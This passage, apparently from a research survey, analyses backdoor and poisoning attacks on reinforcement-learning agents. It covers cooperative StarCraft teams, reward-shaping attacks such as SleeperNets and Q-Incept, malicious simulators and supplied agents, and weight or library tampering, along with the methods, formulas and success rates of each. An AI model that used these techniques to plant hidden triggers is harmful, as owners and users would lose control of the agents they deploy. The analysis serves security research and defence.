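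The attack worked in all nine cases, but the MAPPO teams resisted it best. They won 13% to 18% of triggered battles, while no VDN or QMIX team won more than 5%. On each map, the MAPPO team also lost the most performance when the trigger was absent. Fang and colleagues conclude that MAPPO is somewhat more robust, but they did not test why.

One possible reason is that their training loop draws on stored episodes, whereas MAPPO normally learns from games its current policy has just played. Another is that MAPPO teammates may have sampled their actions during rollback, which would have made the count of changed actions noisier.

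The largest performance loss without the trigger, 7.3%, would be hard for an owner to notice. SMAC researchers usually test a team on 32 battles, of which the clean MAPPO team on 2s3z would lose about 0.7 on average and the backdoored team about 2.9. An owner who had outsourced the training would also have no clean version for comparison.

### What the agents did

On 2s3z, the VDN agents followed the same pattern as on 8m. The backdoored agent left the fight in view of its teammates, who then attacked less and moved more. These observations come from a few illustrated episodes, so they show how the attack can work but not how often it works that way.

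In Pursuit, Fang and colleagues tested only VDN and QMIX, with an attack period of 40 steps. The trigger was an evader that walked around a small square. The team's reward fell during training in triggered episodes but returned to its original level in clean ones. The paper shows these results as training curves and gives no success rates.

Fang and colleagues also compared individual rewards in one clean and one triggered episode that started from the same random seed. Every clean agent earned less during the attack period in the triggered episode. Most didn't recover quickly afterwards, which the researchers attribute to the bad positions the backdoored agent had led them into. But the agents must surround an evader to capture it, so losing a partner could also have lowered their rewards.

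### Misleading the team or leaving it

StarCraft raises the same question, and an earlier experiment helps to answer it. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took control of one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z and left its four teammates unchanged. They ran 500 games for each kind of misbehaviour:

| How the Stalker acted | Team wins | Episode reward |
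|---|---|---|
| Normally | 99.8% | 20.00 |
| At random | 3.4% | 11.10 |
| Took the action its own network scored lowest | 1.0% | 10.52 |
| Followed a policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 0% | 9.39 |

In the third case, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden, even after its teammates had died. The team won only 1% of its games, although the Stalker had not been trained to mislead anyone. On the same map, BLAST reduced the QMIX team's win rate to 1.9% and its reward to 9.86. Hiding also caused 89% as much reward loss as the policy trained to do the most harm. The absence of one unit is probably enough to explain most of BLAST's success on this map.

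The comparison is imperfect because Lin and colleagues controlled the Stalker for the whole battle, while BLAST's agent fought normally until the trigger appeared. A Zealot's absence might also hurt the team less than a Stalker's. Under Lin and colleagues' trained policy, the Stalker hid until its team was nearly defeated, then approached the enemy and usually died. It also sometimes lured teammates away. They trained it only to reduce the team's reward, so luring teammates is not by itself evidence that BLAST needed its two reward terms.

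A larger team might cope better with a deserter. Lanchester's square law, a classic model of combat between units that aim at one another, allows a rough estimate. It measures an army's strength as the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. In the clean battle on 8m that Yu and colleagues chart, four of the team's eight marines were still alive at the end. If q is the effectiveness of a trained marine relative to an enemy marine, the law gives

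8²q − 8² = 4²q, so q = 4/3

Seven trained marines would then have a strength of 7² × 4/3, or about 65, against the enemy's 64, so the fight would be nearly even. BLAST's agent also helps for several steps before leaving. Desertion alone would therefore not explain why the VDN team on 8m won only 3.1% of triggered battles, so the agent probably also hurt the team by misleading its teammates. However, the estimate of q comes from a single battle, and the law ignores positions.

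On 3m, the same value of q gives two remaining marines a strength of 5.3 against the enemy's 9. They would almost certainly lose even if they weren't misled, so the 100% success rate on that map is weak evidence that the agent influenced its teammates. Fang and colleagues don't report a direct control, in which one agent would stand still or walk away for the same number of steps after the trigger.

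### What each part of the reward contributes

Fang and colleagues varied λ for VDN. Their figure for equal weights matches their main result on 8m, which allows a comparison with the 2024 attack on that map. The winning rates in brackets follow from the published success rates and the clean team's 95.6%.

| Reward in the attack period | 2024 attack: success rate (triggered wins) | BLAST: success rate (triggered wins) |
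|---|---|---|
| Without the action-discrepancy term (λ = 0) | 79.1% (20%) | 84.4% (15%) |
| Equal weights (λ = 0.5) | 91.6% (8%) | 96.7% (3%) |
| Action-discrepancy term only (λ = 1) | 13.2% (83%) | 16.4% (80%) |

Adding the action-discrepancy term lowered the win rate when the trigger was present by about 12 percentage points in both attacks. This is the best evidence that rewarding changed actions helps, since the effect appeared with two different partners.

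The new term's advantage is less certain. BLAST's success rate was about five percentage points higher in the first two rows, but the rates also differed by three points in the last row, where the rewards should be identical, so chance or an unreported difference in training could account for much of the improvement. However, random variation is smaller when a team loses nearly every game. In 200 test battles, for example, the standard error would be about 2.8 percentage points for a team that wins 80% and 1.5 for one that wins 5%. The improvement at equal weights may therefore be real. With QMIX, the success rate at equal weights also rose, from 90.7% to 95.1%.

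The 84.4% success rate shows that an agent trained on the failure-observation term alone can usually defeat its team, but not that the selected observation represents a failure. An agent with any other goal during the attack period might leave the fight, which could be enough to lose many battles. Replacing the target with an observation from an ordinary winning battle would test this. If the attack worked equally well, it wouldn't depend on the recorded failure.

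The other ablation compared poisoning rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The attack succeeded more often at higher rates, but the team also performed worse without the trigger. Fang and colleagues chose 5% as the best balance.

They nevertheless poisoned 2% of episodes on 2s3z, and the attack worked just as well there, possibly because each attack lasted longer. In 100 episodes, a 2% rate with 40-step attacks modifies at most 80 rewards, and a 5% rate with 20-step attacks modifies at most 100. The two settings are therefore more similar than the percentages alone make them look.

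### Repeated runs and earlier attacks

Fang and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend five independent runs for SMAC, reported with the median and interquartile range, because separate runs of the same algorithm can give different results. The large falls in winning rate are too consistent across maps and algorithms to be due to chance, but small differences between settings need to be checked with repeated runs.

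The paper also doesn't re-run any earlier attack. It compares them in a table of features, such as the kind of trigger and how long the misbehaviour lasts, but the table can't show whether BLAST does more damage.

The closest comparison is on the 8m map, where Chen and colleagues tested BAT's adversary agent with clean QMIX teammates and the team's reward fell to 8.90. BLAST reduced a QMIX team's reward to 9.67. These figures don't show that BLAST's agent is more harmful than BAT's, but BLAST needed far less poisoned data and no extra network.

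Fang and colleagues varied the balance between the two reward terms and the share of poisoned episodes, but they always kept the modified reward within the range of the team reward.

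## 2023 to 2025: How large the reward change has to be

Suppose an attacker wants a single agent to take a target action whenever it sees a trigger, and uses the fixed reward from the Atari attacks: +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. At the moment the trigger appears, the agent's ordinary action leads to future rewards worth 8. The target action leads to future rewards worth only 3, a loss of 5. Ignoring discounting, the agent learns these values:

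target action: 1 + 3 = 4

ordinary action: −1 + 8 = 7

The agent therefore ignores the trigger. The modified reward favours the target action by 2, but taking that action lowers future reward by 5. More poisoned training would only teach the agent these values more accurately. With rewards of +c and −c, the attacker needs 2c > 5, or c > 2.5. In a real task, the attacker seldom knows how much future reward the action loses, and the amount changes from one situation to the next.

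### Subtracting the future

*SleeperNets* proves that, for a single agent, no fixed c works in every task. For any c, there is a task in which an agent that ignores the trigger survives and receives c at every later step, while the target action brings c once and nothing afterwards. Ignoring the trigger is then worth

−c + cγ + cγ² + … = −c + cγ / (1 − γ)

This exceeds c whenever γ is above 2/3. The paper's threshold is 1/2 because its sum doesn't discount the first of the later rewards. Every term contains c, so raising c doesn't change the comparison.

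The proof fixes c first and then constructs a task whose later rewards are just as large. In one given task, an attacker can often find a c that is big enough, as in the example above. A second proof shows how a fixed reward can damage normal play. A short route and a long route lead to the same goal, and on each step along the way the trigger appears with probability β. An agent that responds to the trigger earns c, and the long route offers one more chance to do so. The agent prefers the long route when γ > 1 − β. At γ = 0.99, this happens once β exceeds 1%. (Here β is a share of steps, not of episodes.)

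The proposed remedy is a *dynamic* reward, which changes with the situation. When the trigger is present, the agent receives

r = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 if the agent takes the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise. V(s′) is the value of the next situation. When the learning algorithm adds the discounted future value to this reward, the two future terms cancel, so the target action is always worth 1 and every other action 0. In the example, the rewards would be 1 − 3 = −2 for the target action and 0 − 8 = −8 for the ordinary one.

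This change lowers the value of a situation from 8 to at most 1, so the agent would learn to avoid places where it had met the trigger. The attacker therefore adds the lost value, here 7, to the reward of the preceding step.

*SleeperNets* proves that, under this scheme, a policy is optimal exactly when it always takes the target action in the presence of the trigger and is optimal for the original task in its absence. The proofs assume that the unmodified environment never produces the trigger, that each triggered observation corresponds to one ordinary observation, and that the attacker knows V. They concern optimal policies, which real training only approximates. In the experiments, the attacker waited until an episode ended and estimated V from the rewards that had followed.

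The tests covered six simulated tasks with one agent each, including Atari games, driving and bitcoin trading. The dynamic attack made the agent take the target action 100% of the time in all six, compared with 57.2% to 99.8% for a fixed-reward attack based on TrojDRL. Agents under the dynamic attack kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return.

Car Racing shows how hard a fixed reward can be to choose:

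| Reward in Car Racing | Target action taken when triggered | Normal return, relative to a clean agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, c = 5 | 18.1% | 96.2% |
| Fixed, c = 10 | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 97.0% |

Doubling the fixed reward made the backdoor much more reliable but ruined the agent's driving. The 73.0% success rate is an average of three very different runs, with a standard deviation of 46.7 points, which fits two runs near 100% and one near 19%. When the researchers left out the future-value term at triggered steps, the dynamic attack's success fell to 22.3% at c = 10, so most of its success came from subtracting the future value.

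However, dynamic rewards have no size limit. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every future step has a discounted sum of about 100, so the attacker may have to insert a reward near −100 into a task whose rewards never exceed 1.

### Keeping the reward within its normal range

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) addresses this weakness, again for a single agent. Many training programs clip rewards to a narrow interval, which removes the excess from an oversized reward. A simple check can also flag, without false alarms, any reward that the environment could not have returned. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacks with no limit on reward size inserted rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5.

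Even the largest bonus within the limits may be too small. In the paper's counterexample, the ordinary action brings a reward of 1 at every later step, while the target action ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, the ordinary action is worth 99, but the largest permitted bonus is 1. Some earlier attacks also forced the agent to take the target action more often during training, but this doesn't help here because it doesn't increase the action's value.

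The new attack therefore changes the recorded action as well. After an episode, the attacker picks a step where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learning algorithm then credits the target action with an outcome that a different action produced. Rathbun and colleagues call this *adversarial inception*.

The original example shows the effect of each method. The last two rows assume that normal rewards lie between 0 and 1.

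| Method | Reward, target action | Reward, ordinary action | Total, target action | Total, ordinary action | Does the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, c = 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 7 | no |
| Fixed, c = 3 | 3 | −3 | 6 | 5 | yes |
| Dynamic | −2 | −8 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Fixed, within range | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | no |
| Within range, recorded action replaced | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | yes |

Rathbun and colleagues prove the same two properties as before, but with rewards that stay within the normal range. The proof covers one agent with a discrete set of actions and a trigger that never appears in ordinary play. It also assumes that the attacker knows the best action in each situation. The practical version of the attack, Q-Incept, estimates the best action from the agent's own games.

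The experiments covered seven tasks, with five training runs each, and kept every attack within the range of rewards observed so far. At the higher of two poisoning rates, Q-Incept reached 100% attack success in five tasks. In Frogger, where one wrong move can end the game, the dynamic reward achieved 0% and TrojDRL's fixed reward 4.4%. Both had reached about 45% at the lower rate, so extra poisoning did not make up for the limit on rewards. In Breakout, all three attacks exceeded 99%. The target action was to stand still, which does a player little harm, so even a small bonus can outweigh it.

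Highway Merge, a driving task, was the hardest to attack. Q-Incept achieved only 61.6% with 10% of steps poisoned. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the task has no negative rewards, so the attacker cannot penalise an agent for ignoring the trigger, and partly because a crash ends the episode and forfeits all later rewards. Designers might be able to use such features to protect other tasks. In CAGE-2, a simulation of defending a computer network, Q-Incept achieved 93.2%, but less than 5% when the researchers left the recorded actions unchanged.

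### Adjusting the reward during training

Ma and colleagues studied the question experimentally, designing 38 backdoors for six single-agent control tasks. Each backdoor linked an abnormal number in the observation to a chosen action. No single fixed reward worked for all of them. As the reward grew, the agent took the target action more reliably but performed its normal task less well.

In their later tests, the same reward was too small for one task and too large for another. With rewards of +1 and −1, an agent landing a spacecraft kept 99% of its normal performance but took the target action only 41% of the time. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, the agent took the target action 99.5% of the time, but its normal performance fell to 44%.

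The UNIDOOR attack adjusts the reward while the agent trains. The attacker waits until the agent has begun to learn its task, because a backdoor is simpler to learn and could otherwise dominate. From then on, the agent earns +r for the target action and −r for any other action on poisoned steps. While the agent does well at its normal task but the backdoor lags behind, the attacker raises r in small increments.

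Once the backdoor's success levels off, the attacker narrows the range of possible values for r. If normal performance falls too far, the current r becomes the upper limit. If the backdoor weakens, the current r becomes the lower limit. The next r is halfway between the limits. For example, with limits of 1 and 9 and r = 5, a drop in normal performance would reduce r to 3, and a later drop in the backdoor's success would raise it to 4.

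Ma and colleagues compared reward rules across 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm:

| Reward rule | Normal performance (1 = full) | Target action taken when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for the target action, −1 otherwise | 0.91 | 58% |
| 10 added for the target action, otherwise unchanged | 0.75 | 74% |
| Adaptive | 0.94 | 85% |

UNIDOOR was less successful on agents that had already been trained, and the cooperative attacks start from agents that already play well. On the six control tasks, UNIDOOR's average success was 87% when it attacked agents during their original training and 75% when it retrained finished ones. Most of the difference came from one task, a walking robot, where success fell from 89% to 33%. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes harder to change the longer it has trained.

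Four of the 13 combinations involved several agents. They used two games, Predator-prey and WorldCom, and two algorithms, DDPG and MADDPG. DDPG trains each agent separately, while MADDPG adds centralised training. The percentages show how often the target action followed the trigger.

| Game and algorithm | Fixed reward, one backdoor | Adaptive reward, one backdoor | Adaptive reward, two backdoors |
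|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, DDPG | 2.8% | 78.2% | 49.0% |
| WorldCom, DDPG | 2.9% | 97.6% | 4.9% |
| Predator-prey, MADDPG | 3.8% | 62.3% | 18.8% |
| WorldCom, MADDPG | 16.8% | 65.4% | 50.0% |

The fixed reward nearly always failed. Movement in these games is continuous, so an agent seldom tries the exact target action, and UNIDOOR therefore replaces some recorded actions too. Its average success in the multi-agent games fell from 53% to under 10% without this step, and to 3% without the adaptive reward. Both changes were necessary, which agrees with the single-agent results on inception.

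These figures measure target actions, not lost games. One of the target actions was to stay in place, which might do a team little harm. Ma and colleagues also don't specify how many agents had the backdoor.

### Making a bad joint policy the best choice

Research on groups of agents without a trigger gives a clearer account of how the rewards of several agents interact. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the theory for agents that learn from a stored dataset. Each agent has its own reward, and the attacker can change all of them to make a chosen joint policy *dominant*. This means that, whatever the others do,

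Qᵢ(s, target action, others' actions) ≥ Qᵢ(s, any other action, others' actions) + ι

The margin ι is a small positive number. An agent that never takes a dominated action will then follow the policy, whichever learning algorithm it uses, even if the policy was poor before the attack.

Suppose two agents choose *left* or *right* once, and the attacker wants both to choose *right*. The first agent's recorded rewards are:

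| First agent's action | Second agent chooses left | Second agent chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a margin of 0.1, the attacker must change the rewards by 0.7 in the first column and 0.5 in the second. If the dataset contains each combination of actions once, the total change for the first agent is 1.2. The attacker has to change both columns because *right* must be better whatever the second agent does. In a group of eight agents with two actions each, every agent faces 128 combinations of the others' actions. With ten actions each, there are ten million. Wu and colleagues show that for some datasets the minimum total change grows exponentially with the number of agents, although it is zero if the target policy is already dominant.

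They also give a condition under which the attack is always possible. With rewards between −b and b and episodes of H steps, it is

ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ

where ρ is the uncertainty in a reward estimated from the data, which shrinks as the dataset grows. For b = 1, ι = 0.1 and 30 steps, ρ can be at most about 0.06 for every situation and joint action. The dataset must therefore contain every joint action in every situation, and at every step. Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions in a single situation, so no ordinary collection of StarCraft battles would meet this requirement.

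A shared team reward would restrict the attacker further. Each agent's switch to its target action would have to raise that shared reward by at least ι, so eight agents would require a reward range at least 8ι wide. In Wu and colleagues' setting, each agent can use the full range.

### Corrupting one agent's payoffs

Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, examined an attacker who can change only the payoff reported to one agent. Each agent maximises its own payoff, so the agents are not a team. They play *strongly monotone* games, which have a single equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Several learning algorithms are known to reach this equilibrium.

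One such game is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms with no costs produce q₁ and q₂ and sell at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂. At equilibrium, each produces 1/3 and earns 0.111. The attacker alters the profits that firm 1 observes, so that its best output always appears to be 0.1 lower than it is. Firm 1 cuts production, firm 2 expands in response, and they settle at 0.2 and 0.4, even though the attacker never altered firm 2's payoffs.

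This attack requires less change to the rewards over time. At the new outcome, firm 1 observes its true profit of 0.08. The attacker has to alter the profit only when firm 1 produces a different amount. If it produces 0.3, for example, it earns 0.09 but observes 0.07. As the firms settle down, these deviations become rarer or smaller, and so do the changes the attacker has to make.

Yao and colleagues prove that the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Their bounds are proportional to T^(5/6) for a fast-converging algorithm and T^(8/9) for a slower one. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds average about 0.10 per round for the fast algorithm and 0.22 for the slower one. The attack therefore needs less corruption when the algorithm learns quickly, and they found that slowing the learning lets a system tolerate more corruption.

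The theorem guarantees that the outcome moves at least a certain distance, but not that the move harms anyone. In the two-firm example, firm 1 is worse off, but the firms' combined profit rises from 0.222 to 0.24. The guaranteed distance shrinks as the group grows, in proportion to 1/n for Cournot competition with n firms.

### The gap for cooperative backdoors

None of these guarantees covers the cooperative attacks of 2024 and 2025. The two single-agent proofs come closest, because only one agent is learning when its teammates' policies are frozen. But the proofs assume that this agent sees the full state, that the trigger never occurs in ordinary play, and that the attacker wants one particular action. On the StarCraft map 8m, the agent sees only part of the battle, the trigger is a series of legal moves, and the attacker wants the team to lose. Treating the agent's whole history as the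 state might satisfy the first assumption, but the proof would still cover only what the backdoored agent does, not how its teammates react.

The results on groups don't fill this gap. Wu and colleagues' attacker changes every agent's rewards, while an attacker in the cooperative setting changes one agent's. Yao and colleagues' attacker also targets one agent, but relies on the others continuing to learn and adapt. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker who influences a learner only through another agent's behaviour, much as a backdoored marine misleads its team. It finds that this is not always possible and that determining whether it is possible is computationally hard. It leaves groups of more than two agents to future research, and its victim is still learning, whereas the marine's teammates are not.

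The counterexample about bounded rewards applies more directly to the two cooperative attacks, because both keep the modified reward within the normal range and leave the recorded actions unchanged. At γ = 0.99, rewards during a 20-step attack period can favour one course of action over another by at most 18.2 times the width of that range. In a task that never ends, the true rewards after the attack period can differ by up to 81.8 times the width, which is enough to outweigh any advantage the attacker can create.

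This matters little on 8m, where battles are short. The attack also worked in Pursuit, where play continued after the attack period. Neither paper varied the size of the modified reward, so their experiments don't show how small it can be before the backdoor fails.

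## 2025 to 2026: Planting a backdoor without access to the reward function

The main attacks on cooperative teams all give the attacker control over rewards during training. They differ in what else they require:

| Attack | Rewards | Networks | Other access during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARNet | changes the team reward | no direct access to the parameters | changes what agents observe and do, using an expert policy |
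| BAT | reverses the team reward | no direct access to the parameters, but adds a network and an input to one agent | changes agents' actions and selects the training episodes |
| Yu and colleagues | changes one agent's reward | retrains one agent and runs the others' trained policies | changes observations and returns the simulator to earlier states |
| BLAST | changes one agent's reward | retrains one agent and runs the others' trained policies | the same, plus recorded games with all observations and team rewards |

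Chen and colleagues assume that BAT's attacker has no direct access to the parameters. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) still groups BAT with attacks that can change the victim's policy at will, because the user hands over the whole training job. The attacker's control of the reward is enough to make BAT a white-box attack.

A contractor loses control of a team once she delivers it, and a backdoor lets her keep some. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that an attacker with this much control would have no need to attack. But their objection does apply to an outsider without access to the training program. Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 are meant to let such outsiders plant backdoors. Only two of them, SCAB and IMPOSTER, have results on cooperative teams.

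### SCAB: a backdoor taught by another player

Developers often train an agent with or against ready-made third-party agents. In SCAB (Supply-Chain Backdoor), the attacker supplies one of these agents. This agent sees only what any player in its position would see and makes only legal moves. The victim's owner keeps control of the rewards, the parameters and the training program.

In a two-player game, the supplied agent usually plays to win. Occasionally it performs a trigger, such as standing still for four steps, and monitors the victim's response. If the victim performs the backdoor actions, the supplied agent starts deliberately losing. The victim then earns more under its true reward function and learns to respond the same way next time. Once the supplied agent has given away a set amount of reward, it returns to normal play. A separate network infers the victim's actions from the supplied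 agent's observations with over 99.5% accuracy.

Losing on purpose doesn't work for a teammate, because it would reduce both agents' reward. In cooperative games, the supplied agent therefore plays badly when the victim ignores the trigger.

In the earlier example of reward sizes, the ordinary action was worth 8 in future rewards and the target action 3. If an opponent gives away 6 after the target action, that action's value rises to 9, which is more than 8. If a teammate makes the team lose 6 after the ordinary action, that action's value falls to 2, which is less than 3. Either way, the victim learns to take the target action, although nobody has changed the reward function.

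In their summary, Liu and colleagues say their attack activates over 90% of triggered actions and cuts the victim's return by 80%. They tested 12 combinations of game, learning algorithm and network in two-player Atari games, injecting triggers at a rate of 3%. Only one combination, an agent with an LSTM playing Boxing, reached both figures. The backdoor worked 91.3% of the time, and the agent's return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on trigger actions. In the other 11 combinations, the backdoor worked between 31.4% and 86.5% of the time.

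Agents with an LSTM were easier to attack than agents without one in all six comparisons. Liu and colleagues think this is because the victim has to connect its response with later rewards. Most cooperative agents in the StarCraft experiments also have recurrent memory, so they might be more vulnerable too.

The cooperative results, which Liu and colleagues call preliminary, come from Volleyball Pong, a game between two teams of two. The supplied agent and the victim were teammates, and the victim's network had no LSTM.

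| Trigger rate in training | Backdoor success | Victim's return, no trigger | Victim's return, trigger actions in 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean victim) | – | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| 3% | 41.7% | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 47.6% | 9.7 | 2.1 |

The first row is a control, which the StarCraft experiments lack. A clean victim loses only 1.7 points when its teammate keeps stopping, so most of the damage in the other rows comes from the backdoor. The attack is less well hidden than BLAST, because even without the trigger the victim's return was 17% to 20% below that of a clean victim. Liu and colleagues also placed the supplied agent on the opposing team and targeted both members of a pair at once. The backdoor then worked 39.3% of the time in one victim and 37.7% in the other.

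SCAB has practical limits too. The supplied agent has to track its own reward and switch between several behaviours, which Liu and colleagues concede a plain neural network cannot do. A user expecting a file of parameters would instead receive a program containing this logic. The attacker also trains the losing behaviour in advance, so she needs a good idea of what the victim's reward depends on, even though she never sees it.

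### Daze: an untrusted simulator

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, describe Daze, an attack that requires no knowledge of the reward. Rathbun also led the work on SleeperNets and Q-Incept, which both depend on changing rewards. In Daze, the attacker develops a simulator that other people use for training. Many robotics simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo, receive an action and return the next state. The user's own code calculates the reward, so the attacker can't read or change it.

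Occasionally, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator ignores the action, returns the same state without the trigger, and lets the agent choose again, so the agent loses nothing. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps. It also marks the agent's observations during those steps so the agent can distinguish them from normal play.

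Random actions perform poorly in almost any task that users train agents for, so ignoring the trigger reduces the agent's reward however the user defines it. In the example, the target action would now be worth 8, because the agent continues as normal, while ignoring the trigger might be worth 2.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears, and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that random actions are never part of an optimal policy and that ordinary play never produces the trigger.

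In three MuJoCo tasks with the trigger in 1% of steps, the agents came close to the target action 92.4% to 98.5% of the time. Their average return without the trigger was at most 6% below a clean agent's. In four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, the success rate was 97.6% to 99.9%. SleeperNets and TrojDRL did much worse than Daze in the MuJoCo tasks, reaching 65.5% at best. The gap may partly reflect that Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both methods to continuous movement, since they were designed for games with a short list of possible actions.

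Every test had a single learning agent. In a team, one agent's random moves might reduce the shared reward only slightly, which would weaken the penalty for ignoring the trigger. The penalty could still be large if it lasted, since Lin and colleagues' test team lost nearly every battle when one Stalker acted at random throughout. A harder problem is that Daze teaches one fixed action, so an attacker would have to know in advance which action makes a team fail.

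### IMPOSTER: copying an agent from its answers

*IMPOSTER* (2025), a student project that Hao-Kai Chang published under the name Unicorn, attacks a cooperative team directly. The attacker can send an observation to a trained agent and see which action it chooses, but she doesn't know the agent's network, its learning algorithm or the reward used to train it. She trains a replacement for one member of the team and swaps it in. The attack requires full access to the environment's transition function, so she still needs an accurate simulator.

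The replacement learns from rewards that the attacker makes up. In clean episodes, steps recorded from the original team earn +1 and the replacement's own steps earn 0, so it learns to copy the original agent. After the trigger, the original agent's steps earn −1, which marks normal behaviour as bad. The replacement's own steps then earn

r = −α(e^(2(c − 1)) + e^(−2δ))

To calculate this, the simulator runs a second copy of the episode in which the original agent keeps playing. The formula compares what the teammates observe in the two copies. In the formula, c is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two observation vectors point in the same direction, δ is the distance between the vectors divided by the sum of their lengths, and α is a positive constant. Identical observations give a reward of −2α, while c = δ = 0.5 gives about −0.74α. The replacement therefore earns a higher reward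 the more it changes what its teammates observe.

The second copy runs from the trigger to the end of the episode, so the comparison includes effects that build up over many steps, unlike the comparison in the 2024 attack. But, as with BAT, changing what teammates observe doesn't necessarily harm the team.

The test task was Simple Spread, in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. Returns are negative, and a higher return is better. QMIX trained the original team. Each average below covers 1,000 episodes:

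| Team | Return without trigger | Return with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −117.90 ± 12.96 | not reported |
| One agent replaced by a clean imitation | −124.53 ± 15.64 | not reported |
| One agent replaced by IMPOSTER | −126.02 ± 16.23 | −143.07 ± 18.65 |
| The same, without the observation reward | −126.15 ± 17.05 | −141.55 ± 18.94 |

The trigger lowers the average return by about 17 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations over episodes, this is roughly one standard deviation. With 1,000 episodes of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8, so chance variation between test episodes can't explain the drop. But if returns are also normally distributed, a random triggered episode is worse than a random untriggered one only about three times in four. The effect is much smaller than in StarCraft, where the trigger led to near-total defeats.

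Differences between training runs are harder to rule out, because Unicorn reports a single result for each setting. With a five-step trigger, return fell by 13.6 points at a 3% poisoning rate but only 6.9 points at 5%, although more poisoning would normally strengthen a backdoor. At 3%, return fell by between 12 and 17 points for all five trigger lengths tested, so some effect is probably real, even if its exact size is uncertain.

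The observation reward contributes little. Without it, the trigger still lowers the return by 15.4 points, so most of the damage comes from teaching the replacement not to behave normally. The backdoor also causes little of the drop in score during normal play. The backdoored team scores 8.1 points below the original, but a team whose replacement is a clean imitation already scores 6.6 points below it.

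The trigger is another weakness of the experiment. It sets all of the replacement agent's observations to zero for four steps. The original agent might also behave badly under those conditions, but the project didn't test this. To use this trigger, an attacker would need to tamper with the agent's sensors or inputs after deployment, which the StarCraft trigger avoids.

### InfrectroRL and TrojanentRL: tampering with networks and software

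An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing the trained network or the training software instead of the training data. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one attack of each kind on agents that play six Atari games.

InfrectroRL edits a trained policy's parameters, directly setting the weights that respond to a trigger. In the earlier two-action example, training had to produce those weights. InfrectroRL turns one neuron in the first layer into a switch that responds only to the trigger's pixels. A path through the later layers carries the signal to the output, where it overrides the agent's usual choice. Without the trigger, the switch stays off and the policy acts as if the neurons on that path were missing. For a network with one hidden layer, Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the policy loses as a result. The limit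 is lower when the missing neuron's connections had small weights.

The edited agents took the target action in at least 99% of triggered cases in every game. Without the trigger, they kept between 85% and 100% of a clean agent's performance. The attacker needs no training data and only minutes of computing time. But the attack is still white-box in that the attacker must be able to change the network's parameters.

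TrojanentRL is hidden in the *rollout buffer*, the software component that stores an agent's recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. A user who downloads the tampered component unknowingly runs the attack during training. When the component detects the trigger, it changes the observations and rewards that the agent learns from. TrojanentRL therefore still relies on reward modification, but the attacker only has to get code into a library and doesn't need access to the victim's training program. Any new network trained with the same component also acquires the backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse*, a 2026 defence paper by Chen, Chin and colleagues, classes both TrojanentRL and InfrectroRL as post-training attacks, which is correct only for InfrectroRL.

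With TrojanentRL, agents took the target action 97% to 100% of the time in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23% to 31% of the time in Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. Vyas and colleagues found the same split when they tested TrojDRL, which changes rewards in a similar way, so the weakness probably comes from the reward method rather than the new place where TrojanentRL hides the attack.

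Neither Daze nor InfrectroRL has been tried on a team of agents. InfrectroRL's trigger is a pattern in a single input, whereas BLAST's is spread over several steps. Like Daze, InfrectroRL needs a target action, which leads to the same difficulty.

### Physical robots and real incidents

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation, but *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* tested an attack on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3. This small wheeled machine used a camera and a laser range scanner to drive to a goal without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. When the robot saw the patch, the backdoor was supposed to make it turn, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle.

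The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then tested them on the robot, using PPO, the single-agent version of MAPPO, and a related algorithm called TRPO:

| Algorithm | Clean policy reaches goal | Backdoored policy reaches goal, no patch | Target behaviour when patch is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.1% | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| TRPO | 93.4% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

Earlier attacks that had worked almost perfectly in simulation did badly on this robot. With PPO, SleeperNets had a success rate of 21.3% and TrojDRL 34.5%. According to the paper, this is because an attacker can change the camera's input but not the laser scanner's, so the same patch appears alongside many different laser readings. The new attack deals with this by training on many varied patches from an image-generating model. Its success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, and to 56.7% when the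 researchers stopped varying the patch's size, brightness and other features during training.

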